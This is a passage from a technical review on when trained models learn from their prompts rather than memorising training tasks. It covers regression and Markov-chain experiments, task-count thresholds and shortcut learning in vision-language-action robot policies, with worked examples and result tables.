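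The *generalising predictor* uses the whole distribution from which the designer drew the training tasks. If each number in w comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum becomes an integral, and the result is *ridge regression*:

ŵ_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their answers, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a line to the examples but shrinks its slope towards zero, and this shrinkage has less effect as the number of examples grows.

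Suppose the inputs are single numbers, σ² = 0.25, and the training pool has two tasks, w = 1 and w = −1. The prompt contains one example, (1, 1). The task w = 1 fits it exactly, so F = 1. The task w = −1 has an error of 2, so F = e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003. The memorising predictor therefore estimates a slope of 0.999, while ridge regression gives 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

Now the prompt comes from a new task, w = 2, and contains the example (1, 2). The task w = 1 fits poorly, missing by 1 and getting F = e⁻², about 0.14. But w = −1 fits far worse, missing by 3 and getting F = e⁻¹⁸. The memorising predictor uses only these two tasks, so its slope is still 1. Ridge regression gives a slope of 2/1.25 = 1.6. The table shows both answers to the query x* = 2. The rows with ten examples repeat the one example ten times.

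| Task | Examples | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task, w = 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2 |
| Training task, w = 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2 |
| New task, w = 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 4 |
| New task, w = 2 | 10 | 2.00 | 3.90 | 4 |

The memorising predictor is almost perfect on the training task after a single example, so the training loss favours it. But it stays wrong on the new task no matter how many examples it receives.

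Despite its name, this predictor uses the task data. If the example (1, −1) replaces (1, 1), its answer changes from 2 to −2. So I(ŷ*;D|x*,θ) is about 1 bit, and the predictor is doing task identification, not complete memorisation. An engineer who swaps support sets between training tasks would see the answers change and might conclude that the model can adapt. The engineer can distinguish task identification from adaptation only by testing the model on a task from outside the pool.

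The same formulas show why more tasks help. With a thousand remembered slopes instead of two, one of them would probably lie within a few hundredths of w = 2, and the two predictors would give nearly the same answer. When w contains many numbers, a random pool of tasks must be far larger to cover the space. In Garg and colleagues' 20-number problem, even the best match among 32 million remembered tasks left a sizeable error.

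In regression experiments, Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that models switch from memorising to generalising once the number of training tasks passes a threshold, and Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced this switch. Goddard and colleagues add that the threshold rose with the number of dimensions, as the argument about filling the space suggests.

Wurgaft and colleagues measure where a network falls between the two predictors by comparing its distance from each. They rescale the result so that 0 means the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 means it matches the memorising one. Suppose a network answers 3.0 in the third row of the table. Its answer is 0.2 from that of ridge regression and 1.0 from that of the memorising predictor, and the two predictors are 1.2 apart, so its score is ((0.2 − 1.0)/1.2 + 1)/2, or about 0.17. This score is more informative than accuracy alone,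 but it requires a problem simple enough for someone to work out both predictors.

### How different the tasks are

A large pool of tasks can still have little variety. Goddard and colleagues separated pool size from variety by making every task a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions. They trained transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of one fixed direction. At 15° the training tasks are all similar, and at 180° they cover every direction. They then tested the models on tasks at all angles.

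With training angles below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well in every direction, including directions at least 55° from any training task. With noisy labels, this change happened at around 135°.

In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of a fixed direction contains about 94% of all directions, and the region within 135° contains over 99%. The models that generalised everywhere had therefore trained on a sample from nearly the whole space. But coverage can't be the full explanation, because in three dimensions the region within 120° contains only 75% of directions, and the change still came at about the same angle. The angle was also about the same in networks with two, three or ten layers.

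To see how variety and number interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, combining 12 angles with 10 pool sizes from 4 to 2,048 tasks and repeating each combination four times. They found three outcomes:

- With too few tasks, the models learned the training tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the training region.
- With many similar tasks, they handled new tasks inside the region but not outside it.
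- With many varied tasks, they handled both.

Spreading a few tasks over a wide region didn't work because the tasks were too far apart. So a designer who doubles the range of tasks may also need to add tasks to fill it.

With short prompts, the models trained on a narrow region beat ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, on tasks from that region. They needed fewer examples because they had already learned roughly what the task would be. The narrow pool may be the better choice for a factory robot that will only handle slight variations on known parts.

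The experiments don't give designers a single angle to aim for, because in a nonlinear version of the problem the change came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues chose the tasks. They measured similarity by the angle between two arrows, which has no agreed equivalent for objects such as sofas, and they acknowledge that it is less clear how to measure similarity for more general problems.

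### More examples of the same tasks

Collecting new tasks is usually harder than collecting more data from old ones. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) tested whether more data could make up for having few tasks in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*. They kept the number of tasks at 24, each a direction in 32 dimensions, and varied the number of training prompts. They compared two one-layer models. The *feature learner* has about a thousand attention weights and learns a nonlinear function for its output. The *kernel learner* expands each input with fixed nonlinear functions and has over 300,000 weights. The table gives their squared errors; always answering zero would give an error of about 1.

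| Model | Training prompts | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learner | 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| Feature learner | 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Kernel learner | 36,864 | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| Kernel learner | 1,200,000 | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With more than 30 times as much data, the kernel learner's error on training tasks fell by more than half, but its error on new tasks barely changed. The same paper's theory predicts errors on new tasks of about 0.36 and 0.67 with unlimited prompts, so both models had already reached their limits. This is partly because 24 directions can span at most 24 of the 32 dimensions, so even unlimited prompts would contain no information about tasks in the other eight.

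By the end of training, the larger model scored better on training tasks but worse on new ones. Jiang and colleagues' deep and shallow networks showed a similar pattern on Omniglot with fixed labels. When the pool of training tasks is small, a larger model can use its extra capacity to fit those particular tasks.

### In-weights learning, and in-context learning that fades

Researchers often describe the choice as between *in-weights learning*, where the answer comes from information stored during training, and *in-context learning*, where it comes from the prompt. In a classification problem used by Wurgaft and colleagues, every item in a fixed pool has a permanent label, 0 or 1. A prompt lists noisy copies of several items with their labels and ends with one of those items as the query. The network can find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label, or it can recognise the item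 and use the label stored in its weights.

A network that recalls the label doesn't need the examples, so in this problem in-weights learning can amount to complete memorisation. But Goddard and colleagues also use the term for their models trained on too few tasks, and even those models had to use the prompt to do well in training, because the queries carry no information about the task.

The make-up of the data affects which solution a network learns. Chan and colleagues (2022), cited by Kirsch and colleagues, attribute the few-shot ability of language models to statistical properties of text. The classification problem suggests how this could work. A stored label is useful repeatedly if the same few items keep returning. But if most items are rare and the prompt always contains a match, copying the label from the prompt is useful every time, while a stored label hardly ever is.

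A network that has learned to use its prompt can later stop doing so. Singh and colleagues (2023) described in-context learning as transient. Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced this effect in all three of their set-ups, where networks returned to memorising late in training.

The mathematical model of Wurgaft and colleagues, which weighs fit against complexity, also predicts when this happens. In simplified notation, the log odds that a network favours the memorising predictor after t training steps on n tasks are

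η = g·t^(1−a)·ΔL(n) − ΔC(n)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity, and g and a are constants fitted to the network. The complexity term dominates while t is small, and the balance tips when η = 0, at

t* = [ΔC(n)/(g·ΔL(n))]^(1/(1−a))

A made-up example shows how sensitive t* is. Let g = 1 and a = 0.5, so the exponent is 2. If ΔC = 10 and ΔL = 0.1, then t* = 100² = 10,000 steps. Doubling the number of tasks might double ΔC to 20 and lower ΔL to 0.08, because a longer list of remembered tasks comes closer to covering the whole range. Then t* = 250² = 62,500 steps, more than six times as long.

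In the urn experiments, the time before fading grew faster than the number of tasks. The formula predicted most of the times well, but in the two longest cases the networks memorised later than predicted. Wider networks memorised more readily, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell as width increased. A task pool that is large enough for one model may therefore be too small for a larger one.

Researchers disagree about what happens with very large task pools. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Raventós and colleagues claimed that above the threshold, longer training only brings a transformer closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, but their evidence on this point comes from urns, while the original claim concerned regression. Their formula allows both outcomes, since t* goes to infinity as ΔL shrinks to zero.

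### A race between two circuits

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* examines the internal workings of a two-layer transformer to explain these changes. Each task is a Markov chain, a table giving the probability that each of ten symbols follows each of the others. The transformer reads a sequence from one chain and predicts the next symbol.

The researchers traced two circuits that solve this problem. The generalising circuit, called an *induction head*, finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the prompt and checks what came next. This works for any chain. The memorising circuit compresses the prompt into a single vector that indicates which training chain produced it, and later layers retrieve that chain's table from the weights. When the researchers took this vector from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was processing chain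 A, the network predicted according to B's table, which is strong evidence that the circuit identifies the task.

The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but the memorising circuit takes longer as the number of chains grows. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and so receives more of the gradient, leaving less for the other, which then develops more slowly. The memorising circuit became dominant with fewer than about 94 chains, and the induction head did with more. In 64 runs with 94 chains and different seeds, some formed the induction head quickly and others hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

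Two interventions support this account. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalisation. Giving the second layer the chain's true identity, which speeds up memorising, raised the number about tenfold, so a designer would need around a thousand tasks instead of a hundred for this network. This second intervention is a controlled version of the leaks described earlier, such as the amplitude code on the sine waves.

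Winning the race doesn't settle the matter for good. With more than 94 chains the network generalised first, but the memorising circuit could still reach a lower training loss and eventually took over. The period of generalisation lengthened as the pool grew, and the fitted curve has it becoming infinite at about 7,000 chains, in proportion to

1/(7,000 − n)²

By this formula, the period would be 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. The paper suggests that beyond 7,000 chains, the network can't store and retrieve them well enough for memorising ever to take over.

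The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no one can train a network forever to see whether it memorises. A separate estimate, based on the falling fraction of chains that the network memorised, puts the limit at about 5,000. The limit also depends heavily on the network. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the tables lowered the limit by a factor of ten. The similarity between 7,000 and the 6,000 and 8,192 tasks of Kirsch and colleagues is probably a coincidence, because they used different networks and tasks and measured when generalisation first appears, not when it becomes permanent.

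### A model whose training can be solved exactly

For a simple enough model, nobody has to infer the course of training from experiments. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, study a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. Its prediction is a weighted sum of fixed quantities computed from the prompt, so the training equations have an exact solution. Along each of certain directions in the space of weights, the value z moves smoothly from its start to its final value:

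z(t) = z_final + (z_start − z_final)e^(−Λt)

Λ is the curvature of the training loss in that direction. Training settles quickly in steep directions and slowly in shallow ones.

The model has 110 trainable weights when its inputs are ten-dimensional. Bai and Huang gave every training prompt its own task and compared 10 prompts with 100. Ten prompts can determine at most 10 of the 110 directions in weight space, leaving at least 100 undetermined. The training loss fell in both cases. The loss on new tasks fell steadily during training with 100 prompts but rose with 10. Early stopping doesn't help with 10 prompts, because training makes the model worse on new tasks than it was at the start.

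Each task appears in only one prompt, so this experiment can't separate the effect of more tasks from that of more data, and the failure with 10 prompts is close to ordinary overfitting. Experiments by Gu and colleagues separate the two effects and suggest that the improvement comes from having more tasks.

### Choosing a task count and a stopping point

A designer can test a new model for the same behaviour, since none of these papers gives the right number of tasks for it. The most useful experiment is to train on a quarter, a half and all of the available tasks, with several seeds each, and to score every model on tasks that none of them trained on. If the score is still rising when all the available tasks are used, more tasks should help. If scores vary widely between seeds, the number of tasks may be near a threshold, and adding more could make the results more reliable as well as better.

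The scores should be recorded throughout training, since the best stopping point depends on which pattern appears.

| Loss on training tasks | Score on new tasks | Likely situation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Never becomes good | Too few tasks, or too little variety | Add tasks or remove clues to the task from the query |
| Barely moves | Poor, perhaps getting worse | A plateau | Continue, or try a larger batch |
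| Falls | Rises, then declines | In-context learning is fading | Keep the version with the best score on new tasks |
| Falls, then levels off | Rises and stays high | The model generalises stably so far | Stop when neither improves |

The score on new tasks may decline both during a plateau and when in-context learning fades, but the training loss distinguishes the two. A model that is losing its in-context learning keeps getting better at its training tasks, whereas a model on a plateau hasn't yet learned even those. The designer needs two separate sets of held-out tasks, one for choosing the stopping point and another for the final score.

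When the budget allows for either more tasks or more examples of each, the results with 24 tasks support adding tasks, at least once the model does well on its existing ones. Shuffling labels is an easy way to create more tasks, but the number of tasks can overstate their variety. For example, the 915 million tasks that shuffling produces from MiniImagenet all draw on the same 64 classes of photographs.

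### How far the numbers carry over

The thresholds don't carry over to natural data. In networks trained from scratch, they range from about 94 chains to 8,192 digit tasks, and in some of Yin and colleagues' runs, models learned to adapt with just fifty objects. The experiments also draw tasks evenly from a known distribution, whereas tasks in ordinary text have no clear boundaries and some occur millions of times more often than others. A model could store the common tasks and learn the rare ones from the prompt, so a single threshold might not apply.

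Kirsch and colleagues suggest that this unevenness may even help. In their experiments, an easily memorised subset of the data got the network past the plateau. They conjecture that language contains many such subsets, but they didn't test this on language.

Prior training also affects how many tasks are needed. Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer only on tasks from MNIST. After 100 examples, it reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR10 when they first passed the images through a network already trained on photographs, compared with 19.4% when they used scrambled raw pixels. Symbol tuning improved large language models with just 22 datasets. Those models had already been trained on a huge variety of text, so the tuning only had to make them rely more on an ability they partly had. A designer who starts from such a model may need far fewer tasks than the experiments with small transformers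 suggest. To find out how many, the designer would have to test the model on tasks that were not in the tuning data or, as far as anyone can tell, in the original training data.

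## Robot policies that ignore their instructions

A robot that follows written instructions can fail in the same way as the pose network, but its task data is an instruction instead of a set of examples. The model that controls the robot, its *policy*, receives a camera image v and an instruction ℓ, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs an action a, a short movement of the arm. Most recent policies are *vision-language-action models*. Developers start with a language model that can read images and train it on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task. The image is the query, and if the policy can infer the instruction from the image, it can learn what to do in each scene without reading the instruction.

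### When the scene gives away the instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain why the image nearly determines the instruction in most robot datasets: people usually record demonstrations by repeating one task in one fixed scene. The ceiling on what the instruction can add is again the uncertainty about the task:

I(a;ℓ|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

If every training scene has only one task, the conditional entropy H(ℓ|v) is zero and the instruction adds no information to the scene. If a scene has k equally common tasks, H(ℓ|v) is log₂ k bits for that scene, and a policy that ignores the instruction will do the right task there once in k attempts on average. A few such scenes barely raise the average H(ℓ|v) of a large dataset. For example, if one scene in twenty has two equally common tasks and the rest have one, the average is 0.05 bits, and a policy that ignores its instructions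 can still choose the right task 97.5% of the time.

Even when tasks share a scene, the instruction matters mostly at the start. Once the arm is moving toward the stove, the image shows where it is going, so most frames of a demonstration probably need no instruction. Xu and colleagues describe a related imbalance, in which each demonstration contains many pairs of images and actions but only one instruction, so the data varies much more in images and actions than in language.

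Combining many datasets doesn't necessarily help. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million robot episodes from separately recorded datasets. Images from different datasets have little in common, so a picture shows which dataset it came from, and each dataset covers a narrow range of tasks. In a simulator, the researchers told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different dataset.

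Xing and colleagues also derive a formula for the link between something relevant to the task, such as the instruction ℓ, and something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint c. Suppose two datasets of equal size share no instructions and no viewpoints, and that the two vary independently within each dataset. The viewpoint then shows which dataset a demonstration came from, which is 1 bit of information, and nothing more. Dividing this bit by the average of the two entropies gives

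2·I(ℓ;c)/(H(ℓ) + H(c)) = 4/(S + 4)

where S is the sum of the entropies of the instructions and viewpoints within each dataset. Xing and colleagues conclude that more variety within datasets weakens the shortcut. However, the formula treats both kinds of variety alike, while H(ℓ|c) does not:

| Each dataset contains | Link, 4/(S + 4) | H(ℓ\|c), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction, one viewpoint | 1 | 0 |
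| One instruction, four viewpoints | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four instructions, one viewpoint | 0.5 | 2 |

Extra viewpoints may make the shortcut harder to learn, but the policy still doesn't need the instruction. With extra instructions, the policy needs information that it can get only by reading them.

### Training a policy without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model without instructions to see how much a policy can do from images alone. On three simulated benchmarks, they compared it with the same kind of model trained normally. RoboCasa consists of kitchen and tabletop tasks, and LIBERO has four groups of tasks, called suites. For SimplerEnv, they trained the policies on recordings of real robots and tested them in a simulator.

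| Success rate | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | near 0% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene belongs to one task, so the image is enough to identify the task. In Goal, the same bowl, stove and drawer appear in different tasks. Each suite has ten tasks, according to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), so a policy that picked one at random would succeed about 10% of the time, which is very close to the 9.8% result. If all ten tasks are equally likely given the first image, H(ℓ|v), the entropy of the instruction given the image, starts at log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

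Lian and colleagues take these results as evidence that standard models often ignore language. The results show that a model can fit much of the data without language, but they don't show whether the normally trained model does so. That model could not have reached 97.4% on Goal without using its instructions. On SimplerEnv, it also did far better than the model without instructions, so the two hadn't simply learned the same policy. Even their training losses weren't very close, at 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without.

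The two models had similar average scores on RoboCasa but differed widely on some tasks. The model without instructions did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet and closing it, with 70% against 46% for the other model, but much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl, with 26% against 60%.

### Changing the instruction of a trained policy

A more direct test is to keep the trained policy and change its instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) does this with five vision-language-action models. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

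| Model | LIBERO Object | LIBERO Goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |

All four models depended more on the instruction in Goal, where tasks share a scene. In Object, the image is enough to determine the task, yet the four models' scores without an instruction ranged from 31.6% to 96.0%. The fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% to zero on Object. So the bound shows when a policy can succeed without its instructions, but not how much a particular policy will depend on them.

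An empty instruction is also unlike anything in training, so it may disrupt a policy even if that policy makes little use of what instructions mean. Replacing the target object's name with another object's name avoids this problem. When the instruction named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 still succeeded in 50% of Object episodes but in none of the Goal episodes. π0.5 carried out the task in 29 of 30 episodes when the instruction told it *not* to. This shows poor language understanding, but the policy may still have used the rest of the instruction to identify the task.

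Grant and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers identified the kind of instruction a model had received with over 99% accuracy, even though behaviour often hardly changed. The models therefore contained this information, but it had little effect on their actions when the scene already identified the task.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that ordinary LIBERO scores conceal when a policy ignores its instructions, because the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as the training tasks, with only slightly different starting positions for the objects. When they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters, the robot made almost the same movements. It also reached for the usual spot after they removed the salad dressing. These are qualitative examples,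 so they don't show how often the behaviour occurs. Zhou and colleagues also report that slightly rewording an instruction can cause severe failures, which suggests that the policies don't all ignore language in the same way.

### Following the instruction to a remembered place

A robot policy can respond to its instruction without locating the named object in the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *scene shortcut*, in which the scene determines where the arm goes, from an *instruction shortcut*, in which the instruction sends the arm to where the named object stood in training. Moving the object doesn't distinguish the two, because the arm goes to the object's old position in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore also kept the scene the same and requested a different object in it.

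| Policy | Same instruction, target moved | Same scene, different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | Goes to the target's old place | Goes to the place for the original task |
| Instruction shortcut | Goes to the target's old place | Goes to the new target's training place |
| Uses image and instruction | Goes to the target | Goes to the new target |

Zhang and colleagues tested six policies on five LIBERO Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly took the scene shortcut. The related models π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly took the instruction shortcut. When they moved the target, five policies almost always went to its old location. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the target in 42 of 200 episodes.

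The scene shortcut is a memorisation solution, since the instruction has little or no effect on the answer. The instruction shortcut is closer to task identification, because the policy uses D to choose among remembered movements. An arm that responds to a new instruction may therefore still be using this shortcut. The memorising predictor in the regression experiments failed on tasks from outside its training pool, whereas a policy that uses the instruction shortcut can fail even on a familiar task when the target is somewhere new, because it relies on D for information that it should get from the query.

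Grant and colleagues found that SmolVLA never succeeded on LIBERO Object without an instruction, which suggests that it depends heavily on language. But Zhang and colleagues found that requesting a different object barely changed where it went. If the two groups tested comparable versions, their results together suggest that SmolVLA needs a familiar kind of instruction to act at all but makes little use of what the instruction says. This matches the earlier case in which memorisation appears only after an update, regardless of which examples are used.

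Grant and colleagues found further evidence of memorized positions by recording π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserting it when the policy was given another. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. On a real robot, they inserted the activity after moving the object 10–15 centimetres from its recorded position, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without the inserted activity, it went to the object. The experiment shows that the activity encodes positions, but not that the policy always ignores the image.

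### Recording several tasks in each scene

Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more data in scenes where several tasks are possible, which needn't increase the total number of demonstrations. Suppose a designer has two camera positions, two instructions and time for 100 demonstrations. If each instruction has its own camera position, the image reveals the instruction and H(ℓ|v) is zero. If the designer instead records 25 demonstrations of each combination, and nothing else in the scene reveals the task, H(ℓ|v) starts at 1 bit.

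Having tasks share a scene seems to counter the scene shortcut, since a policy reached 97.4% success on LIBERO Goal with ordinary training. But it doesn't prevent the instruction shortcut. If the stove is always in the same place, a policy can work out where to move the arm from "put the bowl on the stove" alone. When Zhang and colleagues tested the six policies on Goal with objects moved, success ranged from 0% for OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA to 33.2% for π0.5.

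To prevent both shortcuts, a designer has to make two quantities large:

I(a;ℓ|v) and I(a;v|ℓ)

Including several tasks per scene increases how much information the instruction adds to the image about the correct action. Moving the objects between demonstrations of the same task increases how much the image adds to the instruction. The image can also add a lot because each movement depends on where the arm currently is, so a designer should check specifically that the object's position matters.

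Xing and colleagues similarly recommend varying viewpoints, objects and positions independently within each dataset, and ensuring that datasets share some of them. For existing data, they use augmentation to increase variety within datasets and reduce the differences between them. They report that carefully chosen augmentations reduced shortcuts in π0 and improved its performance in new conditions, in simulation and on a real robot.

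### Separating possible actions from requested ones

For data that a designer can't record again, Xu and colleagues propose *BayesVLA*, which splits the policy into two parts:

π(a|v,ℓ) ∝ p(a|v) · L(ℓ|v,a)

The first part, p(a|v), proposes actions that make sense in the scene. The second, L(ℓ|v,a), scores how well each action fits the instruction. Xu and colleagues train the first part without language, then train the second to choose from its proposals. For grasping, the first part can be an existing model that has learned many ways to pick things up, so it doesn't depend only on the demonstrations for the current tasks.

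Suppose the scene allows the robot to put a bowl on the stove or in the drawer, and the first part gives each a probability of 0.5. If the instruction says "stove" and the second part scores the two actions 0.9 and 0.1, the policy chooses the stove with probability 0.9. But if the demonstrations in this kitchen nearly always used the drawer, the first part might give the stove only 0.02. The same scores then give

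0.02 × 0.9/(0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

and the robot usually does the wrong thing. The method therefore needs a first part that proposes a wide range of actions. It also needs a second part that already knows something about language, because data with one task per scene contains few examples of an instruction ruling out an otherwise sensible action. Xu and colleagues use pre-trained models for this reason, and report better performance than existing methods with unseen instructions, objects and environments.

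LangForce is based on the same formula, but trains everything together. It adds an objective that rewards actions for being informative about the instruction:

log[π(a|v,ℓ)/p(a|v)] = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

In a LIBERO Goal scene with ten equally likely tasks, an observer who saw only the image would give the right instruction a probability of 0.1. If the action reveals the instruction completely, the log ratio is ln 1 − ln 0.1, or about 2.3 nats. In a scene with only one task, the image already gives that instruction a probability of 1, so the log ratio is zero. In its ideal form, the objective therefore gives no reward in single-task scenes, which are the ones that cause the problem.

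The version Lian and colleagues train differs from this ideal. They add 64 *action tokens*, learned vectors that collect the information needed to choose a movement. The network runs once with action tokens that have access only to the image, and once with action tokens that also have access to the instruction. In the image-only run, the objective rewards the network for predicting the instruction from the image and the action tokens. But these tokens don't have access to the demonstrated action, so they can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. Lian and colleagues also hold the term log p(ℓ|v) fixed, so it doesn't contribute to the training gradient. The formula therefore doesn't fully explain why the method helps.

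The evidence that it does help is better. Lian and colleagues tested partial versions on SimplerEnv:

| Version | Success on SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 55.2% |
| With action tokens | 57.5% |
| With both runs, but no ratio objective | 61.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

The ratio objective accounts for 5.2 of the 11.3 points gained. Training the standard model to predict the instruction from the image gave 56.9%, so how LangForce combines this prediction with the action tokens seems to matter. The advantage may be somewhat smaller elsewhere, because Lian and colleagues report the best of several settings they compared on these same four tasks. On RoboCasa, LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%.

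It also did better on a real robot. With four kinds of vegetable recorded in the same scene, it picked up and placed the right one in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the standard model. With a block of a colour not used in training, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2. In both cases the training scenes offered a choice of target, so these gains don't show how well the method works when every training scene has one task.

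Another measurement in the paper is less convincing. On LIBERO Goal, Lian and colleagues estimate H(ℓ|v) from how badly each network predicts the instruction from the image. They report 9.47 nats per token (a word or part of a word) for LangForce and 8.51 for the standard model, and argue that the higher figure shows a healthier uncertainty about the task. But LIBERO Goal has only ten instructions, so the uncertainty about the *whole* instruction is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Both networks were very bad at predicting instructions, so these figures are weak evidence about H(ℓ|v).

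### Making the visual clue unreliable

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, use a method called *task scrubbing* to make the image a less dependable guide to the task. During training, they add a small classifier that tries to name the task from the policy's representation of the image. The full objective is

L = L_action + w·L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets the strength. The classifier learns to reduce its error in the usual way. A *gradient-reversal layer* flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the part of the policy that processes images, so that part learns to increase the classifier's error.

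The clue is still there after training, since a new classifier could identify the task from the image representation. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the representation keeps changing during training, so the rest of the policy can't rely on it and learns to use the instruction, which stays the same.

For the main test, Gerigk and colleagues used a set-up from Xing and colleagues in which each of two LIBERO Spatial tasks has its own camera viewpoint. They then swapped the viewpoints. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of swapped episodes in which the robot attempted the task originally paired with the viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction. The table gives averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing.

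| Model | Success, viewpoints swapped | Shortcut rate | Success, usual viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

Before scrubbing, π0 had a shortcut rate of 99%, while SmolVLA, trained on the same data, had a rate of zero. SmolVLA did take the scene shortcut in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so a model that resists one visual clue may not resist another. SmolVLA's low success before scrubbing must have had a cause other than shortcuts, so scrubbing seems to do more than prevent them.

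π0.5 had the least reliable results. Scrubbing worked in two of its three runs, but the other kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. In another simulator, where the background colour gave away the task, scrubbing raised π0.5's success on swapped backgrounds from 0% to 39% but lowered it on the usual ones from 97% to 57%. On a real robot, a SmolVLA variant went from 0% to 100% when both the cup's colour and the background had been misleading, though this came from one training run per condition.

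Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly by how well the policy did in the swapped conditions, so the reported gains are probably too high. They haven't found a reliable way to choose it from ordinary training conditions alone. Every experiment had only two tasks. With many tasks, the objects in view may both hint at the task and be something the robot needs to see, and it isn't clear how scrubbing would affect them.

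Directly penalising attention to the image worked less well. When Gerigk and colleagues tried this, π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped episodes and succeeded in only 3%.

### Correcting the instruction shortcut without retraining

Making a policy depend more on its instruction can worsen its performance if it has learned the instruction shortcut. Zhang and colleagues tested CAG, a method that compares the policy's movement with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference. When they moved a can of soup, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 episodes without CAG and 5 of 50 with CAG. The arm usually went to the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

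To find out why, they blocked two routes by which the instruction affects π0.5's movements: helping the policy locate the named object in the image, and acting on the movement directly. They counted successful reaches more strictly here, excluding cases where the moved object stood in another task's usual place.

| Change to π0.5 | Reaches to moved objects, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
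| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The policy was therefore already using the image to find the object, but the direct route often pulled the arm back to the remembered place. Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in the original scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so training doesn't penalise the shortcut.

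Their remedy, *Pathway-Separated Guidance*, changes the movement while the robot is running:

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

In this formula, v is the policy's planned velocity, not the camera image. v_g is the effect of the route through the image, v_d is the effect of the direct route, and a and b set the strength of the correction. Suppose the object is to the right and its old position is to the left. The policy plans a velocity of −1, towards the left. Without the route through the image, the velocity would be −1.3, so v_g = 0.3. Without the direct route, it would be 0.2, so v_d = −1.2. With Zhang and colleagues' values of a = 5 and b = 1, the new velocity is −1 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, towards the object.

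This raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO Object with moved targets from 16.6% to 40.8%, while its success rate on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The evaluation included some of the starting positions used to choose a and b, which may have helped a little. RSS, a method that requires training, reached 54.8% on the same moved targets.

The correction works only if the policy can still find the named object. It raised the number of successful reaches for a carton of milk from 0 to 46 out of 50. It didn't help with barbecue sauce, because π0.5 showed little sign of connecting the name with the bottle in the image. It is also unlikely to help π0, which never reached a moved object in this test, whichever route was blocked.
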